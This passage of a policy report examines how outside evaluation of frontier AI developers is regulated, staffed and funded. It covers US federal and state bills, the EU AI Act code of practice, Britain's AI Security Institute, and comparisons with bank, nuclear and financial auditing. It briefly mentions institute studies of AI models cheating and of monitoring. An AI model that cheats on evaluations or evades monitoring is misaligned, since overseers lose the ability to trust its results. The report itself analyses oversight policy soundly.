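The main difficulty with the proposed federal framework is how it would treat state laws. The July version would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block the compulsory audits that California's panel recommends, and perhaps the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) concluded that an earlier draft, from June, was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good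 as written, because it overrode so many state laws.

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, so that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies that want one national rulebook would lose most of what they hoped for if states could add to it. The revised plan would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom had asked for something like this in July, because the original bill gave the government strong powers only once a catastrophe was imminent. The full text of the revision is not yet public.

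A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Donald Trump will still be president. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Even if the bill passed quickly, the largest developers might not have to hire an IVO for about two years. Suppose it became law in March 2027. The department would have 180 days, until late August, to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO six months later, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, until about February 2029. A company releasing models at the pace of Anthropic's autumn releases could bring out some 15 in those two years. The one-year period begins only when the government has licensed an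 IVO with the capacity to take on a client, so if there were no such organisation, developers would never have to hire one.

### Europe's rule and its exception

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers have to test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

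A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. They don't need to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, so the second exception could apply often, and developers could release models without outside testing while still following the code.

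OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers don't depend on the market for evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's revenue from April to September alone, 3% would be about $855 million. The Commission still needs people who can tell when to use these powers, and some of that expertise comes from the same small pool of evaluators. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office.

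### What Washington has now

At the federal level, developers mostly decide for themselves what safety measures to take. The one-page White House accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, but it sets no standard, names no one to check compliance and includes no penalties. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that Trump described the accord as an agreement to "self-police".

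The government also does some testing itself. Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework that lets developers give them access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Thirty days is several times longer than some outside testers get.

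The civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has a less secure position than its British counterpart because Congress has never formally authorised it. The June draft bill would have done so, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If each member of staff costs $600,000 a year with overheads, as METR's costs suggest, $100 million would pay for about 170 people.

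Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants to make government review compulsory. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is strong for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where evaluators may need to know what real attackers can do. Under the bill he introduced with a Republican colleague in November, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations.

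If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release its model. That protects developers from a government that stalls, but a shortage of reviewers would let models through unchecked. The bill would be safer if a missed deadline led to a short extension with limits on the release.

### What a well-funded public monitor can do

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best available test of whether public money solves the problem. The government started it in 2023 with £100 million. The institute says that by 2025 it had about £66 million a year, roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024, and more than 100 technical staff, roughly four times as many as METR has now. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

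This scale allowed the institute to run separate studies of cheating, hacking ability and monitoring in 2026. A nonprofit the size of METR could have managed only one or two of them at a time. Because the institute belongs to the state, its leaders could also take their worries about unreleased models to the prime minister.

But their letter was also an admission that the institute can't insist on seeing those models. It tests under agreements with developers, much as METR does, so OpenAI could restrict the tools it used. The institute also can't fine a developer or stop a release. Money has given Britain a deeper and broader view only of the models that companies choose to share.

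A state institute has other weaknesses that a nonprofit such as METR lacks. It answers to ministers, who may want AI companies to invest in the country, and a new government can change its name or mission. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the American one dropped "Safety" a few months later. Neither change proves that the tests got worse.

### How other industries staff their inspections

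*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares nine regimes for auditing other high-risk industries. It concludes that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need deep access to a model's internals, because these tests involve sensitive information and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could do the rest, including reviews of governance and security and tests that use only a model's outputs.

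They also judged that public bodies may need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. That is several times METR's size but far smaller than the companies' combined workforce. In their view, the number depends on the industry's risk and concentration as well as its size, so overseeing a few large developers would take fewer inspectors than overseeing the same amount of work spread over a thousand firms.

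Anthropic chose bank supervision as the comparison, and METR has more people at Anthropic, relative to the company's headcount, than federal regulators had at America's largest bank in 2012. That year, when JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by a London unit, about 110 resident examiners from two federal regulators worked inside the bank, The New York Times reported. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 2,400. METR has six people at Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, or one for every 900.

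That only partly weakens Jacob Krell's argument from bank examiners. Some of the work is the same at any size, and 110 people can specialise in a way that six can't. The examiners also had legal authority, settled rules on how much capital a bank must hold, and colleagues who had examined the same kinds of loans for decades. METR has to work out what a safe developer looks like while it inspects one. Anthropic's agents also do a growing share of the work but aren't included in its headcount.

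The 2012 losses also show the limits of a large team. The regulators had stationed no examiners in the unit that made the trades, and a hundred more people in the lending departments wouldn't have noticed. Where examiners work can matter more than how many there are, so AI companies should have evaluators where unreleased models run.

Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison because it aims to prevent rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, backed by visiting specialists. Two people can be useful there because a plant changes slowly, its design is on file and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. An AI developer changes its product every few weeks, and nobody has a complete list of the ways that product can fail.

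Financial auditing shows the risk of having auditors paid by the companies they check. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate off a client after five years, and created a board, funded by fees on listed companies, to inspect auditors. Investors rely on audit reports even though companies still choose and pay their auditors.

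Financial auditing is the best precedent for IVOs, though it took a scandal and a new inspectorate to make it work. Some of its rules would affect AI auditors immediately. For example, the FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Depending on how the government read that phrase, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic could disqualify it from auditing Anthropic's compliance. But financial auditors check figures against accounting rules that took generations to write. AI auditors don't yet have equivalent standards, and licensing the auditors can't create them.

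### Who should pay

Industry fees are the largest potential source of money for outside monitoring. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing for research, training and internal use would have raised at least $59 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as donors pledged to METR in its best six months of fundraising. American bank and nuclear regulators already get most of their money from the firms they supervise. Those firms can't refuse to pay, so they can't use the money to reward favorable reports.

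California's panel proposes a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. CalCompute could give universities and small evaluators computing power that no developer can withdraw, which most of the African projects lacked. But a surcharge makes audits more expensive, so some companies would buy fewer of them as long as audits remain voluntary. A charge on training spending or revenue wouldn't have this effect, because a company would owe it whether or not it bought an audit. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers a fee, but only enough to fund their registration.

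A public body can still become dependent on industry money. A regulator funded equally by four companies would lose a quarter of its budget if one moved abroad, and might hesitate to shut one down. Setting the budget first and then dividing it among the companies reduces the problem, because the remaining companies would cover the gap.

Tax funding avoids that link but depends on politicians. An administration can rename or shrink a body that Congress has never authorised, such as CAISI. Public money is best suited to work that needs security clearances or legal powers, such as testing whether models can help with weapons, and to work that no company would fund because the results might be unwelcome. Multi-year budgets would also help public bodies recruit researchers who can earn far more at an AI developer.

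Philanthropy is the smallest and least predictable source of funding, but it can pay for work that neither companies nor officials want done. Somebody has to check whether the IVOs are any good. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on their independence every year, but that office isn't set up to find flaws in a test of a model's hacking skill. METR did that kind of work when it critiqued Anthropic's staff survey in detail.

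Nonprofits could also use a provision in the same bill that lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from developers, but would not have to review those from the public.
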